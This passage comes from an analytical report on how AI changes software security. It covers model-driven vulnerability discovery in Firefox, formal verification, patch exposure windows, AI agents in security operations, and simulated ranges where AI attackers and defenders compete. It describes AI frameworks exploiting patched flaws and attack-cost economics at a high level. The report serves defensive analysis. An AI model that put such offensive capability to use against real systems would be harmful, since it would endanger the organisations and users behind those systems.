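The model also assumes that the last flaw is as easy to find as the first, but the flaws that remain are likely to be the obscure ones. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that allowing for diminishing returns doesn't change the basic pattern. Diminishing returns could still delay the point at which defenders benefit, and organisations with small budgets might never reach that point.

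Defenders may do better than the model predicts if both sides tend to find the same flaws. If each side independently finds half of the 100 flaws, they have about 25 in common, and the attackers keep the other 25 they found. If they have 40 in common and defenders fix them first, the attackers keep only 10. Before AI tools were widespread, the overlap seemed to be small. Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools* cites a model by the security researcher Katie Moussouris in which attackers and defenders had 9% of bugs in common in young software and 0.8% in mature products.

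Two people who run the same AI model on the same code should overlap much more in the flaws they find. Anthropic's models repeatedly reported flaws they had already found, which hints at this. Garrity also identified 18 flaws that someone had patched before Anthropic reported them, although the other finders may have used different methods. Neither observation measures the overlap between attackers and defenders, but both suggest that it is too pessimistic to assume they find flaws independently when everyone uses similar tools.

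Overlap helps defenders only if they fix the flaw first. An attacker with a similar model would probably find many of the flaws in the maintainers' backlog, so those 4,458 reports are more urgent than the same number of randomly chosen flaws. Early access to a model gives defenders a head start, but they lose the benefit if they use it to collect reports that nobody has time to act on.

### Whether later models still find flaws

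If AI has made a program much harder to attack, a later model should find few flaws in code that an earlier one has already searched. In Firefox, which offers the best evidence so far, a later model still found many. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that in early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities there in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it had fixed in all of 2025. Mozilla fixed these, built its own harness and found more with the same model. It then switched to Mythos Preview, which found the 271 flaws fixed in Firefox 150.

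The first search had therefore done little to protect Firefox against an attacker with the next model. But the difference between 22 and 271 exaggerates how much better that model was, because Mozilla had also improved its harness, and a search across many machines covers more code than a two-week collaboration. The counts don't show how much each of these changes contributed.

Three weeks after Firefox 150, Mozilla (2026) published fixes for more high-severity flaws, several of them in the JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs websites' programs. Outside researchers, including a member of OpenAI's Preparedness team, had reported them. Mozilla acknowledged that it had not found all the hidden flaws in Firefox. In September, OpenAI's Astra could still break into a hardened browser. A target can thus become harder to attack with the previous year's tools and still be vulnerable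 to newer ones.

A cleaner test would give a new model the version that an earlier model had helped to repair, with the same files and computing budget. Finding only a few new flaws would suggest that hardness had risen a lot, while finding a few hundred would suggest that it had hardly changed. The overlap between two searches would also help estimate how many flaws remain. If one search finds 200 flaws and an independent one finds 50, including 40 of the same ones, the first search has probably caught about 80% of the flaws, or 200 out of 250. However, two searches with the same model would overlap more than independent ones, which would make the estimate of remaining flaws too low.

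The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* reports the optimistic view of Bobby Holley, Firefox's head of technology, that the defects are "finite" and that defenders can at last find all of them. Some of the flaws that AI found in Firefox were 15 or 20 years old. Developers add new flaws every year, but each old flaw only has to be fixed once, so the first thorough search may bring a gain that later searches only have to preserve. Mozilla also plans to have models scan each change as programmers submit it, which would catch some new flaws before they reach users.

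A change in a program's design can protect it for longer than fixes to individual flaws. Researchers had repeatedly escaped Firefox's sandbox by tampering with prototypes, the shared templates from which JavaScript objects take their behaviour. Instead of fixing each weakness separately, Mozilla made these templates unchangeable by default in the browser's most privileged process. When its engineers later read the logs of AI searches for flaws, they saw many attempts to escape this way, all of which failed. A stronger model cannot rely on this method either, though it may find another.

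### Proving that flaws are absent

Formal verification can show, within limits, that no flaws remain in software, which searching for flaws cannot do. A person or program writes a specification, a precise statement of what the software must always or never do, and then proves mathematically that the software obeys it. Experts once needed years for this. For example, verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

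AI is well suited to writing such proofs because nobody has to trust its output. A proof checker, a small program that tests every step, rejects an invalid proof however convincing it looks. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that a model's tendency to make things up therefore does little harm here, since the model has to try again whenever the checker rejects a proof.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how, in October, Anthropic and the company Theorem turned existing fuzz tests into specifications, and Claude proved that the code met them for every input up to a fixed size. Fuzz tests are small programs that feed varied inputs into part of a library to see whether it crashes, so they ordinarily cover only the inputs that have been tried.

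EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude produced proofs for 239 fuzz tests across 123 open-source libraries. Each proof shows that the compiled test program finishes normally on any input smaller than 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs apply to programs that do one thing at a time, running on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and Linux. RISC-V is simpler to model than the x86 design used in most servers.

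The proofs do not cover functions that the tests never call, larger inputs or other kinds of processor. They also do not rule out logic flaws that leave the program running normally. If the furniture shop's photograph software were among the 123 libraries, a proof could rule out the false-size flaw, as long as a fuzz test reached the resizing code. But the shop's server would probably have an x86 chip, and the proof would not strictly apply to the version running there.

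OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 180 million lines of proof in total, or roughly 33 lines for each processor instruction in a typical program. Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a library that reads XML. In such cases the proof covers the repaired program, so users have to install the fix to benefit.

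Some of these limits are already shrinking. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a checked proof for a complete x86 program running on Linux, including the standard library it depends on. The proof covers only one program, but most servers use x86 chips. Claude also proved more than the absence of crashes in one case, showing that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a compression method, follows the published standard. Such a proof can also rule out logic flaws, as long as a standard exists and describes the right behaviour.

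Most software has no such standard. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and how to model the system. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, but their point holds regardless, because a proof checker cannot tell whether a specification has left out something that matters. *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, from the security company Galois, is more hopeful and suggests that defenders may be able to stop racing to patch. That seems plausible for memory errors in widely used libraries, where the rule "never write outside your own memory" is easy to state and applies to every program. It is much less plausible for an online shop, whose owner would have to specify exactly who may see which order and who may change a price.

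A proof applies to one compiled version, so maintainers need a new proof whenever they change the code. If AI makes it practical to produce one for every release, maintainers could permanently keep memory errors out of the covered functions, however good the attackers' next model is at finding flaws.

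## From a published patch to a protected system

A patch protects only the systems on which someone installs it, and it can make the others easier to attack because it shows where the flaw was. When the furniture shop's software firm releases a version that rejects photographs with impossible sizes, anyone who compares it with the old version can guess that the old one accepts them. Attackers who knew nothing about the flaw now need less skill and time to use it, so the shop's server is less hard than it was before the release until someone installs the patch there.

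Attackers still have to turn this information into a working exploit, and AI shortens that work. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) describes a hacking group, APT45, that sent an AI model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check exploits for them. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that by November, Google and its incident-response firm Mandiant had found an AI framework that exploited patched flaws without human input.

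A defender's discovery sometimes starts the race between customers patching a flaw and attackers exploiting it. An AI research agent called Hacktron found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, and the flaw was made public in February 2026. One group of attackers exploited it within four days of disclosure and five more within seven (Markovic, *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, 2026). Customers who patched at once ended up safer, but those who waited a week were probably in more danger than if Hacktron had never found the flaw, unless attackers would soon have found it themselves.

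Online services largely avoid this problem. The provider repairs its own servers, so customers have nothing to install and attackers have no patch to study.

### Calculating the exposure window

The exposure window is the installation time minus the exploit time, or zero if the result is negative. If both are measured in days from the release of the patch, with *P* for installation and *E* for the first working exploit, then

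window = max(0, *P* − *E*).

*E* is negative when attackers have an exploit before the patch exists. The furniture shop had *P* = 20 and *E* = −19, so its window was 39 days.

Suppose one firm installs patches in 7 days and another in 45.

| Situation | Faster firm's window | Slower firm's window |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits take 30 days | 0 days | 15 days |
| Exploits take 2 days | 5 days | 43 days |
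| Exploits take 2 days, and both firms halve their patching time | 1.5 days | 20.5 days |
| Exploits exist 7 days before the patch, with the original patching times | 14 days | 52 days |

Both firms are worse off in the third row than in the first, even though they patch twice as fast. To get back to their original windows, the faster firm would have to patch in 2 days and the slower one in 17.

Faster exploits also make it riskier to delay patches for testing. When exploits took 30 days, the faster firm had 23 days to spare and could have tested its patches for another three weeks without losing security. Once exploits take 2 days, each extra day of testing adds a day of exposure. In the last row, even a firm that installs every patch immediately is exposed for a week, so it needs other defences.

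### The volumes of 2026

Microsoft fixed 1,413 flaws in October 2026 (Kovacs, 2026, *Microsoft Patches Record 1,413 Vulnerabilities, Including Exploited Windows Zero-Day*) and another 1,093 in November (Selden, 2026, *The patch tsunami is here, and it’s not someone else’s problem*). October's release alone fixed more flaws than Microsoft fixed in all of 2020, the previous record year, with 1,261. Microsoft credits language models for the increase (Krebs on Security, 2026, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*).

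Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) gives the broadest counts, covering software from all makers. Selden quotes its disclosure figures up to July, and Woollacott's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) gives the monthly averages for exploited flaws.

| Google's count | Earlier period | Later period |
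|---|---|---|
| Flaws disclosed in a month | 5,045 (January 2026) | 10,477 (July 2026) |
| Flaws exploited, monthly average | 10.5 (2025) | 18 (January to August 2026) |
| Zero-days exploited, monthly average | 8 (2025) | 11 (January to August 2026) |

Excluding zero-days, the count covers flaws that attackers first exploited after a patch was available. It rose from about 2.5 a month to 7, which accounts for more than half of the total increase. Google's researchers raise the possibility that attackers find it easier to have AI analyse patches and disclosure notices than to look for new zero-days.

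Nearly every developer mentions zero-days in its capability thresholds. A model that was good only at exploiting patched flaws could contribute to the faster-growing kind of attack without meeting a condition that counts only zero-days.

The effects of more exploited flaws and longer windows multiply. Suppose a tenth of the flaws in Google's count affect the slower firm's software. At the 2025 rate and with a 15-day window, the firm has an average of 0.5 exploitable flaws open at any moment. At the 2026 rate and with a 43-day window, it has 2.5. Halving its patching time would reduce that to 1.2, which is still more than twice the original 0.5.

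### What the counts can show

The number of fixes depends on how thoroughly people searched as well as on how many flaws there were, and it leaves out the flaws that remain. So a record number of fixes does not show how hard a target has become to attack, and November's lower total is not evidence that Microsoft is running out of flaws to fix. The number of fixes also does not measure how many customers have installed the patches.

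Record-keeping also affects the disclosure counts. Zero Day Clock, a public website that tracks exploitation, attributes part of the growth to a rule change that lets more organisations issue CVE numbers, the standard identifiers for published flaws. This makes the growth in discoveries look larger than it is. Markovic notes that cloud providers often fix flaws found by AI without requesting a number, which makes the growth look smaller.

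Counts of exploited flaws are more relevant because they reflect what attackers do. By Google's count, attackers exploited only about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed from January to August 2026. Most therefore posed little immediate danger, although a single exploited flaw can affect thousands of organisations. Estimates of the number exploited vary widely. Google recorded 141 over those eight months, while Zero Day Clock found 674 new entries in several public catalogues of exploited flaws. Zero Day Clock's total includes older flaws because the website dates each one by when a catalogue first listed it.

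All of these counts miss attacks that nobody noticed. Browsers accounted for less than 10% of the zero-days that Google saw attackers exploit in 2025, down markedly from 2021 and 2022. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) takes this as a sign that browser hardening is working, but adds that attackers have become better at hiding. Total exploited zero-days rose from 78 in 2024 to 90 in 2025, within the previous four years' range of 60 to 100. A record 48% of the 2025 total affected business software and equipment. This pattern is consistent with a hardness baseline that is rising for browsers while other targets stay easier to attack.

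### Time to exploit and time to patch

Google's figure for the average time from patch to exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant's annual report, estimates the latest figure at −7 days, meaning that exploitation began on average a week before the patch came out.

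A few zero-days that attackers used secretly for months can pull the average time from patch to exploitation far below zero, so the average does not describe a typical flaw. If attackers exploit nine flaws 5 days after the patch and one flaw 115 days before it, the average is −7 days, but a firm that patches within 5 days is safe from nine of the ten.

Estimates differ on how many exploited flaws leave defenders any time to patch before attacks begin. By Google's averages, about a quarter of the flaws exploited in 2025 were not zero-days. VulnCheck, which Selden cites, identified 432 exploited flaws in the first half of that year and found evidence of exploitation on or before the disclosure date for only 32%. VulnCheck has a much longer list and measures from disclosure, not from the patch. If its list is more representative, fast patching can prevent far more attacks than the figure of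 −7 days suggests.

When attackers exploit a flaw after its disclosure, they now do so very quickly. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the security company Rapid7's finding that, in the third quarter of 2026, attackers exploited high- and critical-severity flaws an average of three days after disclosure. This average may be slightly too low, since a quarterly report can miss flaws that attackers exploit later. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* describes an extreme case in which an attacker built a working exploit for a critical flaw nine hours after its disclosure and aimed it at government organisations.

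Defenders, meanwhile, have become slower by some measures. Verizon's annual study of data breaches includes patching figures from 13,000 organisations. These figures concentrate on flaws in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's (CISA) list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that the median time to fully patch a flaw rose from 32 days to 43, and that organisations had fully fixed 26% of the listed flaws, down from 38% a year earlier. The study covers incidents up to October 2025, before the surge in AI-assisted discovery of flaws, so AI cannot explain most of the decline.

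The 40-day difference between Verizon's 43 days and Rapid7's three is not a reliable estimate of the typical window, because the two figures come from different years and different sets of flaws, and one is an average while the other is a median. Still, a typical organisation in Verizon's data would have had to cut its patching time by more than 90% to keep up with the average attacker in Rapid7's.

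The security company Qualys, which supplied Verizon with more than a billion patching records, attributes the slowdown to a growing workload in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026). The median time from detecting a flaw on a machine to fixing it held steady at 9 days. This is much shorter than Verizon's 43 days, probably because an organisation must fix every affected machine before a flaw is fully patched. But the number of cases, each being one listed flaw on one machine, grew from 69 million to 527 million in four years. Four weeks after CISA listed a flaw, 35% of cases were still open in 2025, compared with 27% in 2024.

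Abbasi concludes that only automated patching can close the gap, not extra staff and tools. Qualys sells security automation, so it has an interest in this conclusion, and some of the growth could come from monitoring more machines. But the data support the narrower point that organisations can patch more cases and still fall behind. They patched 30% more cases before CISA listed the flaw than in the previous year, yet the share patched that early fell from 16.6% to 12.1%.

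### Why patches wait

A company usually tests a patch before installing it widely, in case it breaks other software. Someone then has to approve the change, and many systems can restart only during a scheduled quiet period. A researcher quoted by Axios said most companies need more than nine hours just to convene the people who approve patches. Krebs on Security reports that Microsoft's very large releases put extra strain on the teams that test patches.

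Testing a patch is worth the delay when it saves more, on average, than the added risk of attack costs. Suppose the furniture shop needs five days to test a patch, and an untested patch has a 2% chance of breaking the checkout page, which would cost $10,000. Testing then saves an average of $200. Selden cites a survey by the insurer Hiscox in which the average cyberattack cost about $52,000. At that cost, waiting five days loses more than $200 on average if the chance of an attack through the flaw is above about 0.08% a day. Few flaws carry that much risk, since attackers never use most of them. But a flaw that attackers are already exploiting on servers like the shop's could easily exceed that level, and the shop should patch it without waiting.

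Some systems never receive the patch. Microsoft planned to stop updating Windows 10 in October 2025, but has since extended free updates until October 2027. When a maker ends support, *P* becomes infinite for every flaw found afterward, so the exposure window never closes. Patches for newer versions can make this worse by revealing flaws that the old version shares.

Routers and security appliances at the edge of a network are another weak point, attractive to attackers because they can be reached from the internet. Most lack the monitoring software that runs on ordinary computers, according to Charrier and colleagues, so an organisation that patches such a device late may not notice that someone has already used the flaw. Slow patching extends beyond old or unusual equipment. Tenable, a security company that also contributed to Verizon's study, grouped the known exploited flaws by type of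 product. In nearly every group, more than half of the affected machines were unpatched, and development tools did worst, according to Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026).

### Shortening the wait

Automatic updates remove the delay while administrators notice a patch and find time to install it. If the furniture shop had updated automatically a day after the release, its window would have been 20 days, the same as its competitor's, instead of 39. But automatic updates also spread a faulty patch quickly, so many organisations update a few machines first and the rest a little later.

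AI could make testing faster, which would ease the choice between risking a broken checkout and staying exposed for longer. If the shop could test a patch in one day instead of five, testing would be worth the delay for any flaw with less than about a 0.4% daily chance of an attack, five times the earlier limit. Selden recommends AI for analysing, ranking and testing patches, but does not measure how much time it saves.

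Ranking patches by urgency can help a great deal because attackers exploit so few flaws. If they exploited Microsoft's October flaws at the rate Google found for all software, they would use about three of the 1,413. A system that flagged 5% of the patches as urgent and caught 80% of the flaws attackers later used would leave about 70 patches to rush and miss, on average, fewer than one of those flaws. According to Axios, some security companies already offer small language models for this work and say they are cheap enough to run continuously.

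Organisations can also rank flaws by whether attackers have already used them. Only 26 Microsoft flaws had entered CISA's catalogue in 2026 by the October release, and Krebs on Security quotes an expert who recommends starting with those. But a flaw enters the catalogue only after someone has been attacked. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, warned that for widely used, internet-facing products, defenders have less and less time to wait for confirmed exploitation. Predictions based on past attacks could also become less reliable. Attackers have ignored most flaws partly because each exploit took effort, and as AI reduces that effort, they may start to use flaws that once seemed safe to leave.

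In June 2026, CISA gave civilian federal agencies three calendar days to deal with the most serious flaws, partly because hackers use AI (Satter, *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise*, 2026). The deadline applies when a flaw is exposed to the internet, attackers are already exploiting it, they can automate the attack, and the attack gives them full control (Smith, *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*, 2026). CyberScoop reported that at one large agency CISA studied, only 1% of flaws fell into this group, while 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. Agencies have until about 7 December to meet the new deadlines, so it is too early to tell how many can.

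Even a three-day deadline leaves systems exposed for 10 days if attackers had the exploit a week before the patch. Patching a flaw does not remove an intruder who has already used it, so CISA also requires agencies to check for break-ins through the most dangerous flaws, according to the security company Tenable.

When a patch would take too long or does not exist, an organisation can make the flaw harder to reach. CISA's directive lets agencies disable a vulnerable system or take it off the internet instead of patching it, and Selden advises companies to cut off outside access first and then patch at their normal pace. The exposure window, as defined here, is still open, but outside attackers can no longer use the flaw directly. The furniture shop could have stopped accepting customers' photographs on 20 March and kept selling furniture while it tested the patch until 9 April. It could not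 have done the same with a flaw in the checkout page, which the shop needs online to sell anything.

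## AI in detection and response

Good security operations can stop an intruder before serious damage even when a flaw hasn't been fixed, for example if an analyst disconnects the furniture shop's server. Many defenders are far too slow for that. *CORTEX* (2025), a paper on AI agents that sort alerts, cites an IBM figure of 241 days to identify and contain a breach.

### Who performs each step

A server records logins, running programs and network connections, and monitoring software checks these records against rules that describe suspicious behaviour. A match produces an alert. In a step called triage, someone closes the alert as harmless or passes it to an investigator, who works out how the intruder got in and what else they reached. Defenders contain the damage by isolating the server or locking a stolen account. They recover by removing whatever the intruder left behind, changing passwords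 and restoring clean copies.

Most alerts that reach a security operations centre (SOC) are harmless, and there are too many for people to read. *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026) reports a survey in which 55% of alerts were never investigated. The Russian opinion article *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск* (Antipov, 2026) cites another survey, in which organisations received nearly 3,000 alerts a day and left 63% unhandled. Dropzone AI and Vectra AI, which ran the surveys, both sell products for this problem.

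AI now does part of the triage and investigation. In Dropzone's survey, 39% of respondents used AI in full production, and 39% used it for investigations without human direction. AI's role in containment varies by product. SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026) describes a product that automatically locks out intruders when it detects with high confidence that someone has taken over a Microsoft 365 or Google account. Prinos and Brush (2026), in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, observe that AI components in leading products for protecting individual computers increasingly act in place of the customer's own rules. Other response systems prepare an action but need a person's approval to block. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are moving at machine speed, defenders are still in meetings*, which covers a survey by the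 software company Ivanti, organisations automate predictable work first and are slower to automate work that involves several teams.

Antipov argues that companies can let AI investigate alone but should set tighter limits on its power to block systems, remove people's access and close cases. Those limits make sense where a mistake is expensive. An administrator can quickly unlock an employee's account, but disconnecting a furniture shop's payment server stops its sales.

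Human approval does not reliably correct the AI's mistakes. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) simulates an analyst who recognises 90% of real attacks. When the analyst checks every alert instead of about one in eight, the false-alarm rate falls from 12.6% to 0.7%, but detection also falls from 97.1% to 88.5%, because the analyst wrongly dismisses some attacks that the system had caught. Analysts can also defer to the AI. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025), an AI agent made analysts much more productive at checking suspicious emails, but they checked less carefully when the agent had judged an email harmless. The paper concludes that the agent might as well close those emails itself, which saves time but leaves nobody to catch the attacks it misses.

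### AI defenders in simulated networks

A cyber range is a simulated network for testing attacks safely. In a conventional range, nobody patches machines or blocks intruders during the exercise. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) added AI agents that hardened the machines, watched for intrusions and responded while an AI attacker was at work. They report that the attacker's success rate fell to between 0 and 55%.

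Claude Opus 4.6 was the attacker in every test with a defender. The defender was either the same model or alias2-mini, a smaller model that an organisation can run on its own computers. The alias2-mini model comes from Alias Robotics, where most of the authors work.

Two of the networks, with 6 and 30 machines, came from the open-source platform MHBench. Each session on these networks lasted an hour, and the attacker scored by capturing "flags", markers hidden on the machines. The other two came from CYBER RANGES, a company that supplies exercises to governments and armed forces and employs several of the other authors. One represented a technology company with about 20 machines, and the other represented a healthcare provider and a government agency with about 15 between them. On the CYBER RANGES networks, the researchers counted the machines the attacker fully controlled. They also ran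 the attacker on all four networks with no defender present.

| Network | No AI defender | Opus 4.6 defends | alias2-mini defends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines, one defended | 6 of 6 flags | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| 6 machines, all defended | 6 of 6 flags | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| 30 machines, one defended | 20 of 30 flags | 18 to 21 of 30 | 18 to 20 of 30 |
| 30 machines, all defended | 20 of 30 flags | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
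| Technology company | 11 of 13 machines found | 6 of 13 | 11 of 13 |
| Healthcare provider and agency | 16 machines | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

The upper limit of 55% comes from the technology company, where the attacker took 6 machines instead of 11. The range of 0 to 55% therefore leaves out the less successful defences. Defending a single machine barely helped on the larger MHBench network, because the attacker went around it, and alias2-mini did not reduce the number of machines the attacker took at the technology company.

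Defending every machine stopped the attacker completely on both MHBench networks. On one of them, a single Opus 4.6 agent with control over all 30 machines did this for $1.31. But the defenders on that network blocked so much traffic that every server became unreachable, even to legitimate users, and the scoring did not penalise this.

At the technology company, Opus 4.6 changed the staff passwords and blocked the attacker's address, and the attack took 12 hours instead of 4. The attack still succeeded because the defender had left the default passwords on its own monitoring tools, whose records revealed a new administrator password. The smaller model noticed the attacker after about 20 minutes, while Opus 4.6 took about two hours. But the smaller model changed no passwords, and in the fourth hour it accidentally locked itself out.

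On the network with two organisations, Opus 4.6 detected the attacker after 32 minutes and shut it out 16 minutes later. The smaller model never detected the attack but also lost no machines, because strong passwords and limits on login attempts were already in place. Comparing these tests with the one without a defender exaggerates what the defenders achieved, because the attacker had much less time in the defended tests. One lasted seven hours and the other under five. Without a defender, the attacker took over 16 machines, at least one of them outside the original 15, in five sessions totalling about 48 hours. It took over only three in the first session, which lasted about four hours.

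Each combination of defender and CYBER RANGES network had only one run, and the main text doesn't give the number of repeats for MHBench. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues acknowledge that results vary and need statistical testing. On the CYBER RANGES networks, the defenders had a 30-minute head start, administrator passwords and a full description of the network. The attacker was noisy despite instructions to be stealthy, so the researchers think they probably overestimated how well the defenders detect intrusions. The results are good evidence that AI can quickly lock down a network it controls, but weaker evidence that it can find a careful intruder.

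### Finding an intruder in the records

*Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026), from Simbian, a company that sells AI for security operations, reports that models did badly at finding attacks in raw records. Each model received a database of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows records and had to mark the malicious events without alerts or hints. To pass, a model had to find at least half of the malicious events for every attack tactic, such as stealing passwords or moving between machines. The best of the five models, Claude Opus 4.6, marked only 3.8% of malicious events on average and reached that level on 5 of 13 tactics.

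Simbian later announced results for 11 models, all of which failed. Williams (2026), in *Simbian cyber defence benchmark finds all 11 AI models fail*, reports that Opus 4.6 was again the best and found an average of 46% of the evidence per tactic. This may be compatible with the 3.8% figure, because an average across tactics gives rare tactics as much weight as common ones. For example, a model that finds 9 of 10 events for one tactic and 20 of 990 for another averages 46% per tactic but finds only 2.9% of all events.

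The pass mark is demanding, since a defender may need to find only one event to start an investigation. Simbian also has a commercial interest in the result, because a benchmark that unaided models fail helps it sell its own system. It tested the models with a simple program around them, and its chief executive said that models needed a sophisticated harness and that Simbian's system reached 95% accuracy with customers.

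Independent research supports the point about harnesses. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026), a study from two US universities and Google, tested five common ways of organising an AI agent on 1,247 alerts, 225 of which came from attacks. Every approach missed at least 40% of the attack alerts. The agents often closed an alert because a search found nothing, although they might have searched in the wrong place. Asking an agent to review its own decision made the results worse. In one approach, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 correct ones to wrong ones.

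The researchers then divided the work among agents. Some gather evidence and propose a decision, another challenges the proposal, and a judge decides, requiring stronger evidence to close an alert than to pass it on. With the same underlying model, this system missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to people. Its published scores imply about 12 false alarms among the 1,022 harmless alerts. At that rate, an organisation with 3,000 mostly harmless alerts a day would have about 35 false alarms to check, which is manageable.

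These results may be too optimistic, because the researchers designed the system after studying failures on the same alerts. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from two kinds of scanning early in the attack, and only two came from the intruder gaining higher permissions. However, an agent that misses one alert can still catch the attack through another. If an intrusion sets off five alerts and the agent has an independent 40% chance of missing each, it misses all five about 1% of the time. The real chance is higher, because an agent that misjudges one alert will probably misjudge similar ones.

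AI scores much higher on other tests. In *SIR-Bench* (2026), an agent recognised 97.1% of real attacks. The paper puts experienced analysts at 85 to 90%, though they did not work on the same cases. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested newer models on 31 questions about two simulated intrusions. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 93.9%, but it scored 50% without seeing any records, probably because the exercise is old and public. Claude Fable 5's result is more convincing because it scored 88.4% with the records and only 14.6% without them. Most of the questions came with answers from earlier in the investigation, so the models had far more guidance than in Simbian's test.

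Kassianik and colleagues also found that extra spending often helped more with attacks than with investigations. Raising DeepSeek v4 Flash's budget from $0.80 to $2.10 per attack task increased its success rate from 76% to 86%. Doubling its budget for investigations from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score by less than one percentage point. This is not a general rule, since GPT-5.5 gained more on investigations. But paying for more searches may not help a defender whose agent searches the wrong records.

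### A skilled team and its own cloud platform

The AI Security Institute used AI to look for weaknesses in its own research platform on Amazon's cloud. The institute's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes two weeks of work by its engineering, security and cyber teams. They searched a separate test copy of the platform, which had the same defences but no real data, and assumed that the attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access.

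The teams tried three methods. A coding agent reviewed the source code, an autonomous agent tried to reach data it was not supposed to see, and a security researcher worked with a model and approved each action. The code review was the easiest to start and produced the most reports of serious problems. But many of these problems were less serious than reported or could not be exploited, and experienced engineers had to sort through the reports, so the code review took more human time than either of the other methods.

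Both methods that tested the running system found a weakness in how the platform kept its users apart. An ordinary user could combine five steps to reach other people's work and data. The institute's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed this weakness. The institute fixed it and several others. One model found it for less than £150, and AI processing for the whole project cost less than £1,000. Staff time probably cost much more, since the teams had to build the tests, check the findings and make the repairs.

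The exercise also tested detection. A basic commercial alerting system flagged nothing the autonomous agent did. A more advanced system, which scanned the cloud platform and ran sensors on its machines, flagged some of the agent's more aggressive behaviour. An organisation with the same platform and weakness that relied on the basic system could have received no warning.

The institute does not report how much harder the platform became to attack. It could estimate this by running the same agents against the repaired version and comparing the time and money they needed. The case does show that a skilled team can use AI to remove weaknesses that no software maker's patch would fix, because they lie in how the organisation set up its own systems.

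### The same software with different defences

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, the attacker took over the undefended technology company by using default and reused passwords and ordinary administration tools. It exploited no software flaws, so patching would not have stopped it. The full takeover took 4 hours 11 minutes without a defender, 4 hours 45 minutes against alias2-mini and 12 hours 9 minutes against Opus 4.6. With so few runs, the difference between the first two times could easily be chance. But the takeover took nearly three times as long against Opus 4.6 as with no defender, which suggests that better defence can make a target considerably harder without any change to the software it runs.

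Two furniture shops could install the same patches on the same day but differ greatly in hardness. One might have unique passwords, good monitoring and an AI agent with permission to isolate the server at night. The other might use a factory password and leave weekend alerts unread until Monday. The two shops would count as equally hard under a threshold that defines targets only by their software.

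Better detection can make one condition of OpenAI's High threshold, about whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", much harder to meet. Evaluators will not see the difference if they test models on networks without defenders. Better detection has little effect on the threshold's other condition, about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, because a model can find a flaw and build an exploit on a private copy of the software, where no defender is watching.

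## Whether large organisations harden faster than small ones

Organisations differ a great deal in how hard they are to attack, and AI will probably increase some of those differences. The evidence that larger organisations are harder to attack is much weaker, and in one large survey from October 2026 the bigger companies looked worse. One reason to expect large, rich organisations to harden faster than small ones is that AI helps defenders most when they have people who can act on what it finds.

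### Why attackers left weak firms alone

Many firms neglect basic security, yet most of them have escaped serious harm. In the UK government survey that Murphy and Stone cite, only 40% of businesses had adopted two-factor authentication, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year. Murphy and Stone attribute the lack of serious harm to a shortage of skilled attackers, since well-paid software jobs drew many capable people away and the risk of arrest deterred others.

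An attack is worth attempting when the chance of success times the gain exceeds the cost. Suppose a thief has a 3% chance of taking £10,000 from the furniture shop, so an attempt brings in £300 on average. A skilled person who needed 20 hours at £50 an hour would spend £1,000, so they would leave the shop alone. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites NCSC tests in which a full attempt by an AI model on a simulated company network cost about £65. At that price, the thief would make an average profit of £235 from a shop whose defences had not changed. The models in those tests got only a little more than halfway through the attack, so a successful attack would cost more, but attempting the shop would still be profitable at four times the price.

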